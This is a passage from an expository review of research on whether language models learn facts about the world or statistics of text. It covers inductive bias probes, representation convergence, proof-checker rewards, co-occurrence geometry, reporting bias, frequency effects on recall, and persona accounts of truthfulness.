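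In Othello, for instance, they assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and these always share a label. A model can't know the label of a board it hasn't seen, but if it thinks in terms of boards, it should at least give the same answer for two games that reach the same one. Write φ(x) for the state that a sequence x leads to, and m_D(x) for the model's answer after it has trained on dataset D. The two measures are

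R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

where the probabilities run over many datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the model *respects* the state by treating equal states alike, and D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* different states. Both are necessary, because a model that always answered 0 would respect the state perfectly and distinguish nothing. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

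Their main example is planetary motion, for which they use a version of the test that handles continuous quantities. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

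The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance r between them. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of masses, positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself, and then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where the distance doesn't appear at all. A simple nearest-neighbour method that had access to the true state led to the correct law every time.

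The transformer didn't need to infer a small planet's mass from its positions, which would be impossible because that mass hardly affects the orbit. The researchers gave it the true force at two points in every test system, after which only the distance still varied. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses and got another nonsensical formula. In a smaller test, they gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and a few of the force values, without saying what the values represented. The models' guesses for the rest were mostly poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data. Models have improved a lot since, so this part of the evidence may be out of date.

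The Othello results bear more directly on what text teaches. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned two transformers, one pretrained on 20 million games and one with no pretraining. Pretraining barely changed the R-IB score (0.70 against 0.71) but lowered the D-IB score from 0.84 to 0.62. So the pretrained network was more likely to confuse different boards than the other one, even though its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time.

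The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards when both allowed exactly the same next moves. The trained transformer's D-IB score was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs that allowed different moves, and the other four types of network tested showed the same kind of gap. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues had noticed that late in the game, their network often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable.

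This looks like a contradiction of the earlier Othello results, but I doubt that it is one.

Two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones later, so by the theory of belief states the activations must encode the board. Other results from Vafa and colleagues support this. When they trained the networks to predict which player had more discs, which depends on the board and not on the legal moves, earlier training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. Most likely, the network encodes the board but, after only 100 labelled examples, generalises mainly by legal moves. The main test also used only ten-move openings that reorder the same moves, so it provides little evidence about later positions.

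If language models behave similarly, a small set of truthful answers might not be enough to make a model generalise according to truth, even if it encodes the truth. The model could instead group statements in whatever way was most useful for predicting text, such as by whether people tend to say them.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the planetary model's failure to find the law of gravity partly to how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than the tokens for opposite ends of the solar system, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It only partly succeeded. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the trained tokens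 had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, so the model had little chance of finding a law that depends on accurate distances.

In a simpler one-dimensional test, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues got around this by giving the model the coordinates as plain numbers. Small errors then built up as the model extended an orbit from its own predictions, but adding noise to the inputs during training largely cured that.

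Even so, Newton's law did not emerge. When the model could see the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). It seemed to be doing what the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, which was to fit an ellipse and follow it. When Liu and colleagues let the model see only two positions, the result reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The reason is that over a short time step Δt,

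r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the position and a the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. With two positions in view, the acceleration is the only thing missing, so the model has to compute it.

The model that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. An ellipse is also a fact about the world, though not the one the researchers hoped the model would learn. Training on prediction favours the facts that predict best from the available context, which may not be the ones that carry over to new problems.

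The proposed fix has some weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which showed that the model encodes the force. This doesn't show that the model would apply the force to a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests. All their orbits also had the same central mass. In the original data the star's mass varied, and two positions aren't enough to determine it, so the model would need at least three. They also chose to show the model two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know.

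### Shared world or shared data?

If models learn about the world, different models should develop similar representations, since they are all learning about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening, and called it the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The main evidence was that more capable models had more similar representations, even when one had trained on images and another on text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes the hypothesis as the idea that images, text and brain activity are all projections of one underlying reality.

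Similarity is hard to measure because two models' activations have different dimensions and no common coordinates. One method takes a set of items, finds each item's nearest neighbours in each model, and counts how many neighbours the models share. With ten neighbours per item among 1,000 items, two unrelated models would share about 1% of those neighbours by chance. Other methods compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

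Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. They corrected for this by calculating the scores that would arise by chance if the items in the two models did not correspond. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. Image models and text models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds a link between performance and similarity only with the measure that counts shared neighbours, and adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local measures (of neighbours) and the global ones (of overall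 arrangement) also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

The remaining agreement is real, but it may not come from the world. Language models train on much of the same web text, and the theorem by Marconato and colleagues suggests that they would agree with one another even where that text is wrong. Agreement between image models and text models is better evidence, because a camera records a scene regardless of what anyone believes about it. But people choose what to photograph, and they probably favour many of the same striking subjects they write about. A more informative test would use items for which text and reality are known to differ, and check which of the two the models agree on.

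### Feedback from proof checkers and tests

Some training signals avoid the problem of shared beliefs because no person judges the answer. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A developer can have a model attempt a theorem, run the checker and reward the model if the proof passes. The checker would reject an invalid proof however many people believed the theorem, whereas a majority of five annotators accepted the false claim in the goldfish example 68% of the time. Software tests are similar, in that the developer runs the model's program and compares its output with the correct one.

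Bender and Koller anticipated this exception. They concede that a model could conceivably learn what Java means from unit tests, which pair an input with the output a program should give, if its developer equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. Developers who reward a model for passing tests supply that interpretation, so even by Bender and Koller's standard, such a model learns from more than form.

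Researchers have extended this kind of training in several directions. According to *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026), an earlier system, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, used the checker's feedback for training and to guide its search for proofs. The same paper applies such feedback to repairing failed proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's verification in the process of finding a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to formal verification, which means proving that software meets its specification.

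People's beliefs can still affect the results through the choice of what to check. Someone has to translate a theorem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, the checker will approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought of, so a program can pass them all and fail on another input. The method also works only where a computer can settle the question, whereas checking the claim about goldfish would require an experiment.

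## How the statistics of text shape what is learned

Most of what a language model learns comes from text that no program can check, including the map of cities that probes recovered from Llama-2. Writers mention nearby places together more often than distant ones, so a model could arrange places correctly just by tracking which names occur together, without knowing geography.

### From word counts to a circle of months

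Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what such counts can produce. They started with word embeddings, an older kind of model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers and learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur within 16 words of each other. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

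M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j)

An entry is −2 for words that never appear together, 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that appear together three times that often.

Training a word embedding is approximately equivalent to finding the strongest *eigenmodes* of this matrix. An eigenmode is a pattern φ, with one number per word, that the matrix only rescales, so Mφ = λφ for some constant λ. The embedding of word i has one coordinate, √|λ|·φ(i), for each of the strongest eigenmodes. Anyone who has the matrix can therefore calculate the embeddings without training.

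For some groups of words, the patterns follow from a simple regularity. January and February occur together about as often as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*, meaning that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar.

In an example with invented numbers, let the entry be C(0) = 1 for a month with itself and halve with each month of distance, to 1/2 for neighbours and 1/64 for months six apart. Distance wraps around the year, so December and January are neighbours. Number the months m = 0 to 11 and try the pattern cos(30°m), which rises and falls once a year. For any month m, the two months at distance d contribute

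C(d)[cos(30°(m − d)) + cos(30°(m + d))] = 2C(d) cos(30°d) · cos(30°m)

The right-hand side is the original pattern times a number that is the same for every month. The matrix therefore only rescales the pattern, by

λ₁ = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos 30° + C(2) cos 60° + … + C(5) cos 150°] − C(6) ≈ 1.98

The pattern sin(30°m) has the same constant. Together, the cosine and the sine give each month a point on a circle, with 30° between neighbours, like the hours on a clock. Patterns that repeat two or three times a year are also eigenmodes, but their constants are only about 0.98 and 0.61, so the circle dominates. (A flat pattern has a larger constant, but it gives every month the same coordinate and doesn't affect the arrangement.)

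Real text comes close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted months in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The distance between two months predicted their entry in the matrix with an R² of 0.87, and neighbouring months in the embedding were typically 31° apart. Karkada and colleagues also found the circle inside Gemma 2 2B, a full language model. "May" is in the wrong place in word embeddings because it is also a verb, but the language model moved it onto the circle once the prompt made clear it meant the month.

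Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet. Their eigenmodes are again waves, from slow to fast. A linear probe can recover a date from these waves because a sum of them can approximate a straight line. With r coordinates, the probe's squared error shrinks roughly as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places. For the 48 contiguous US states, a formula in which co-occurrence depends only on distance gave patterns similar to those in Gemma, so a model may need little more than co-occurrence counts to learn a map that a probe can decode.

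The curve of years also has kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute them to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those wars, which weakens the symmetry. The wars didn't change the length of a year, so the kinks are a clear case of a text variable (how much was written about the wars) distorting a map of a world variable (time).

### Erasing the links between months

The theory seems to depend on how often months occur together, so Karkada and colleagues tried removing that information. They summarise the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the co-occurrence matrix, not the text. For every pair of months, they set P_ij to P_iP_j, the value expected if the months occurred independently, and left all the other counts unchanged. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still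 formed a circle in the right order, and the embeddings closely reproduced the erased values.

Their explanation is that many other words also follow the seasons. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while for "beach" it is the other way round. Suppose that each seasonal word i has a peak time of year t_i, and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − t_i)]

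where g is largest at the peak. If words are otherwise independent of each other, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K depends only on the time between the two peaks. The symmetry is now a consequence of a hidden cause, the time of year, that touches many words at once.

This also explains why the circle survived. The erasure removed 144 of the 625 million entries, while the seasonal pattern appears in the entries of every seasonal word. The pattern's λ grows with the number of such words, but the damage from erasing the months stays the same size.

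Karkada and colleagues checked this with a matrix of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the links between months. They could recover the order of the months from this matrix, but not from one that used the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, in place of the seasonal words. They chose the seasonal words using the known order of the months, so this test doesn't show that someone who didn't know the calendar could have found those words. The test on the full vocabulary didn't require choosing words this way.

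### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. Moving every month forward by one leaves the co-occurrence statistics roughly unchanged, and other sets of words have their own symmetries of this kind. They prove that these symmetries determine which shapes the embedding can contain, while the text determines how strongly each shape appears.

They tested this on 371 Bach chorales, treating each chord as a word. If the co-occurrence statistics don't change when all chords move up by the same interval or when inversion swaps major and minor, the 24 major and minor chords should lie on interleaved circles. Chord co-occurrence in the chorales had this symmetry to a good approximation (R² = 0.82). The chords' positions matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and they followed the order of the circle of fifths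 from music theory.

Their other example was the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts this sphere and finer wave patterns on its surface. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the right order in five of the seven models.

They then looked for the sphere in text. In general Wikipedia text, co-occurrence had essentially no relation to positions in the sky (correlation 0.01), because the names mostly had other meanings there. In four star-observing guides, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.45, although the guides together were 130 times smaller than the Wikipedia text. The embeddings from the guides showed a rough sphere, with an average similarity to the true positions of 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the largest language model.

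This result is weaker than it looks, because Storan and colleagues chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because they had such a correlation. But it makes sense that star positions would enter a corpus mainly through books that cover the sky region by region. Storan and colleagues estimate that 32 to 64 times as much such text would give a sphere as sharp as the language model's.

### Structure of the corpus, structure of the world

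All of this is consistent with the claim that models learn about the world. Months occur together in a regular pattern in text because what people do depends on the time of year, such as skiing in winter and swimming in summer. Karkada and colleagues explain the circle with a hidden variable, the time of year, which is a variable of the world that reaches the model through the statistics of the corpus.

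But their work makes a map weaker evidence. If pair counts are enough to produce one, then finding one in a large model doesn't show that the model can reason about places, or that it has more than a good summary of which names appear together. The interventions on Othello networks are stronger evidence, because editing a network's internal board also changed the moves it predicted as legal. The theory also applies equally to true and false associations. If most writers placed a town in the wrong region and mentioned it alongside the towns there, the model would have an equally tidy map with the town in that region.

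Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, describe text as a lossy observation of the world, from which the world's real state may not be identifiable. This hardly matters for months and cities, because the text follows the world closely. Cases where text and world differ are more informative about which of them a model learns.

### Spleens and bananas

One source of such cases is reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Besides their counts of murders and crashes, Gordon and Van Durme looked at Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. It found 934,721 instances of the claim that a person may have eyes and 1,568 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. In web text, mentions of someone being late were about fifteen times as common as mentions of someone being on time.

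They also report an earlier evaluation of 480 of Knext's claims. People judged claims more acceptable if the program had extracted them at least twice rather than once, but further repetitions made little difference.

In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models inherit this bias. They asked people how often 521 common objects have each of eleven colours. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because people rarely mention a colour that readers already expect. More generally, a colour word came before only 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, compared with 20.3% for objects such as shirts that can be any colour. The language models' colour distributions were closer to those in the text than to people's judgements.

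Those models were small by later standards. Liu and colleagues, whose study of typical colours found that very large models overcome some of the bias, ran the same test on models up to a thousand times larger. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, the results were:

| Source of the guess | Correct colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts in Google's books | 43.9% | 0.44 | 1 |
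| RoBERTa, 335 million parameters | 42.9% | 0.48 | not given |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 53.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 73.2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

As PaLM grew, its answers moved towards people's judgements and slightly away from the counts. The largest version scored only 53.0% without the five worked examples that Liu and colleagues put in the prompt, so part of the improvement came from showing the model what kind of answer they wanted. They also point out that the counts cover only phrases of two or three words. A large model could still have learned the answers from text, either by picking up the right colour from longer passages or by learning that people use "most" when they describe what is typical.

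Scale has not helped equally with all concepts. Kamath and colleagues tested image-and-text models on spatial relations, counting, negation and time, which captions rarely mention. On average, the open models scored 54 points below people, and adding translated captions from other languages didn't help. They think colours are easier because "black" looks similar on a shoe and on a horse, so a model can combine what it learned about each. "Before" has no consistent appearance, because a photo taken before a game looks nothing like one taken before an exam. If they are right, a model can infer an unstated fact by combining things people do mention, but where it can't, more data of the same kind will not help much.

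### Does the count cause the answer?

A model's answers can match word counts without being caused by them, since both may reflect the same facts. Testing for causation directly would mean changing the counts, retraining the model and seeing whether its answers change, which takes a lot of compute. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated the effect from existing models instead.

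They asked models to fill in sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in ___". A model that ignores the word "born" might answer Chicago, the place that its training text mentions most often with Obama. For each subject, they compared the answer that co-occurs with it most often with the runner-up, and adjusted for how often each pair occurs:

P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σ_c P(ŷ | s, c) P(c)

Here s indicates whether an answer is the one that co-occurs most often with the subject, c is a range of co-occurrence counts, and ŷ indicates whether the model gives that answer. do(s) means setting s rather than observing it. The effect is the difference in ŷ between the two settings of s.

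The word that appears most often with a subject is frequently also the correct answer, so knowledge could be mistaken for counting which words appear together. Elazar and colleagues therefore included sentences that need a different answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___", which one model still completed with France. On this test, a model that always gave the right answer would score 0.2 points, and one that always picked the word that appears most often with the subject would score 100.

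BERT-base, a widely used model from 2018, scored 18.5. The average over 25 retrained copies was 17.8, so the score wasn't an accident of one training run. Untrained networks scored close to zero. The effect varied by subject matter, from almost nothing for people's occupations to about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers. It also depended on the kind of model, as a version of RoBERTa trained on the same text scored only 5.8.

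These numbers measure a causal effect only if the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which they acknowledge can't be tested. For example, pairs that occur together often may also occur in clearer sentences. The results for sentences with "not" are harder to attribute to such a factor, because understanding those sentences would not lead a model to answer with the word that co-occurs most often.

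Zhang (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found a similar shortcut in models that learn new facts through fine-tuning. The models learned which words occur together, which was enough to answer simple questions but not to reason with the facts. Text that implied a fact without stating it worked better, presumably because the models could no longer use the shortcut. This suggests that a sentence like "Both my legs hurt" could teach a model more than we would expect from its rarity.

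### Frequency in newer models

Newer models know far more, but how often something appears in text still affects what they get right. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divides subjects into three groups by how many statements the database Wikidata has about them. It reports that GPT-5.4's recall, the share of known facts it produced, rose from 0.24 for the least popular group to 0.39 for the most popular. Its precision, the share of its statements that were right, stayed between 0.75 and 0.79. For obscure subjects, the model mostly produced fewer statements rather than a larger share of wrong ones.

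*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall improves with model size and topic frequency. Larger models correctly recall less-cited scientific papers, but each step towards rarer topics requires a disproportionate increase in size. Average scores therefore make a model look more reliable on rare topics than it is.

Some errors of this kind are unavoidable in a model that has only been pretrained, even if every sentence in the corpus is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can't infer a birthday from a rule, so it has little to learn from when the text mentions that birthday only once.

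Frequency can also mislead a model about subjects that appear often in its training text. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a model that gave the wrong answer when asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery, which text often links to computer scientists, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that for the least popular subjects, 1% of answers were false and driven by an association with the subject, while 94% were other errors. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%. Association therefore accounts for about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% of those on the most popular.

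A fact's frequency relative to competing facts matters, as well as its absolute frequency. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), models trained only on true statements still gave false answers, because more popular knowledge crowded out less popular knowledge. The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of their relative popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds a related bias toward popular options in multiple-choice questions, where the correct option is often less well known than the wrong ones. Across 22 models, the probability that a model gave to a name alone had an average correlation of 0.70 with the number of views of the matching Wikipedia page.

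Still, models learn more than how often each string appears. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separated how often text mentions a thing from how often it uses a particular name for it. Both frequencies predicted whether a model answered correctly, but when the question used the standard name, the total across all names was the better predictor. The model must therefore connect the different names to some extent, as it would if it represented the thing itself.

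Frequency also affects what researchers can find inside a model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 in Olmo models between how often a fact's subject and object occur together and how linearly the model represents the relation between them. A linear probe could therefore work well on a common relation, such as a country's capital, and fail on a rarer one that the model stores in a more complicated way.

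The strongest models may have more trouble retrieving facts than storing them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Frontier models had encoded the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones, but were much less likely to recall the rare ones without first reasoning at length. A model could likewise have stored both the myth about goldfish and the studies that contradict it, and still produce the myth more readily because many more people have repeated it.

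## Models of the people who write: simulators and personas

Whether a model repeats the myth about goldfish or reports the studies that contradict it also depends on who seems to be writing. Many researchers think language models generally infer what kind of person wrote the text so far and continue it as that person would.

### Inferring a careful writer

Suppose half of all writers are careful and get 95% of their statements right, and the other half are careless and get 40% right. Before reading anything, a predictor should expect a statement to be correct with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675. If the first three statements turn out to be correct, Bayes' rule gives

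P(careful | 3 correct) = 0.95³ / (0.95³ + 0.40³) = 0.857 / 0.921 ≈ 0.93

and the probability that the next statement is correct rises to

0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.40 ≈ 0.91

The first three statements could be about rivers and the fourth about goldfish. Readers can learn something about the writer from them, but nothing about goldfish.

In this example, a mistake is much stronger evidence than a correct statement. A correct statement multiplies the odds that the writer is careful by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a mistake divides them by 0.60/0.05 = 12. A single mistake after three correct statements lowers the probability that the writer is careful to 0.53, and the next statement is then correct with probability 0.69, almost the same as at the start. So a model that predicts well should make more errors after a text that contains an error, even if it has the information to get the next statement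 right.

The calculation assumes that the predictor can distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones. A predictor that had learned only which statements tend to come from the same writers could do just as well, but nothing in it would indicate which of the two groups was careful.

### Four versions of the idea

Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next. His toy encyclopedia illustrated both claims, and he also cites an experiment on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that neuron at a very high or very low value let them control whether the network wrote praise or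 complaints.

Andreas adds that if the writers of a corpus disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything. It only represents the beliefs of whichever writer it is currently modelling.

The essay *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, gives this separation a name. The network is a *simulator* and the characters in its text are *simulacra*. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course, although those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. In the same way, a wrong answer may reflect the character that the prompt set up and not the limits of the network. (A "human simulator", in research on getting models to report what they know, is a different notion: a system that answers with what a human would conclude.)

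According to janus, a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, at any skill level up to its own limit. janus also rejects the idea that the network is an actor that wants to play its roles well. Such an actor would want to make text easier to predict, but in pretraining the network's outputs never affect the text it predicts, so training doesn't reward that goal. This argument is weaker for current models, because developers now also train them on scores for their own outputs.

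Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, emphasise that the model doesn't commit to one character in advance. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a model can answer each question consistently with its earlier answers without ever picking one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could avoid this by writing the object in hidden notes, so the test is less informative for models that reason privately before they reply.

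They also use role-play to explain false statements. Suppose a model whose training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup says that France are the champions. A person who said this would sincerely believe it. On their account, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. They suggest that sampling the model's answer repeatedly can help distinguish this from other kinds of falsehood. If the model is making something up, its answers should vary a lot. If it has stored the wrong information, they should stay the same. If it is playing a liar, they may also stay the same within one conversation, but should change with what the listener already knows.

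Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, pretraining gives the network a range of hypotheses about what the "Assistant" in a dialogue is like. Each training example, with a prompt x and a response y, then favours the hypotheses that predicted the response. Written as Bayes' rule, this is

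P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) · P(y | x, persona)

This is the same calculation as for the careful writer, except that the update changes the network's parameters, so it carries over to every later conversation.

| Version | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas | Researchers can read a writer's traits from the activations and change the text by editing them | Editing the traits makes no difference to the text |
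| *Simulators* | The network plays characters with opposite goals equally readily | The network pushes text towards one outcome, whoever is speaking |
| Shanahan and colleagues | Regenerated replies vary among the options that still fit the conversation | The model reveals the same object every time, without notes |
| Marks and colleagues | Training on one behaviour also brings out other traits of people who behave that way | Training changes behaviour in ways that fit no plausible character |

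The persona selection model is probably the hardest of these to refute, because its proponents can explain strange behaviour as a poor simulation. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect and then apologised, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to combine two ideas about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says "no" to questions that look like tricks. They may be right, but researchers could explain almost any odd behaviour this way after seeing it. Predictions they make before training a model are better evidence.

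### A shared truthful persona

In the worked example, careful writers are careful about everything. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that real text has a similar pattern, which could explain how models learn to separate true statements from false ones without truth labels. Sources that are usually right, though never right about everything, may share other features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. If a model groups these sources into one "truthful persona", it can apply that persona to topics on which it has seen text from only some of them.

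They tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, with questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. A linear probe on Alpaca's activations at the end of the question could partly predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, better than guessing. Alpaca hadn't written anything yet, so the probe must have relied on cues from the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

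Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. By their own human ratings, its share of truthful answers rose from 31.7% to 58.0%, although the test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the share to 6.7%. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question-and-answer datasets of the same size did not help, which suggests the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions.

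A simpler explanation is that the model learned to reject the premise of a question, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also tested the model on a second set of 83 misconceptions. On this set, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 30.7%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads to new questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

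They also ran a synthetic experiment in which they controlled who was truthful. They invented arithmetic operators, each with two possible meanings, and randomly chose one meaning to be true. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Each training equation began with a symbol for the agent who wrote it. In one version of the data, some agents used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time and others at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different selection of operators.

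The researchers then had small transformers continue equations in which an agent used an operator it had not used in the training data. When the data contained a consistently truthful group, the networks predicted that truthful agents would be right about the new operator and untruthful agents would be wrong. Without such a group, the predictions showed no clear pattern. The networks even predicted that the most truthful agent would be wrong, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator.

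Probes could also read both answers from the activations, whichever agent was speaking. They recovered the true answer in at least 92% of cases and the false one in at least 79%, compared with less than 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The networks seem to have computed both answers and then output one depending on the speaker. If large models do the same, fine-tuning might make them more truthful just by changing which answer they output.

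But the researchers chose the "true" meanings at random. If they had swapped the words "true" and "false" in their notes, every training equation would have stayed the same. The networks therefore learned which agents agree with one another. A truthful persona is an author variable, and it follows the truth only as far as the sources in that group are right. If respectable newspapers repeat the goldfish myth, this persona will repeat it, and a probe for truth may respond to the persona instead. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with most experts, and they don't claim that models have robustly learned what is true.

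### What a character or a user believes

Text also depends on the beliefs of the people it describes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories in which a character may or may not know about a change. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk, and gave it one label for whether the character believes it and another for whether an all-knowing observer would.

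They fitted linear probes to the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Many heads encoded the observer's belief accurately. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Some heads encoded both beliefs at once, so the model could represent what Noor thinks separately from what is in the pitcher.

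To see whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that meant "the character believes this but the observer does not". Accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on stories where the character was mistaken and fell from 95% to 85% on the other stories. The model got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect. For a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the push raised accuracy on stories with mistaken characters from 47% to 74%, but the model got both versions right only 38% of the time, up from 37%, so the push seems to have mostly changed which answer it favoured.

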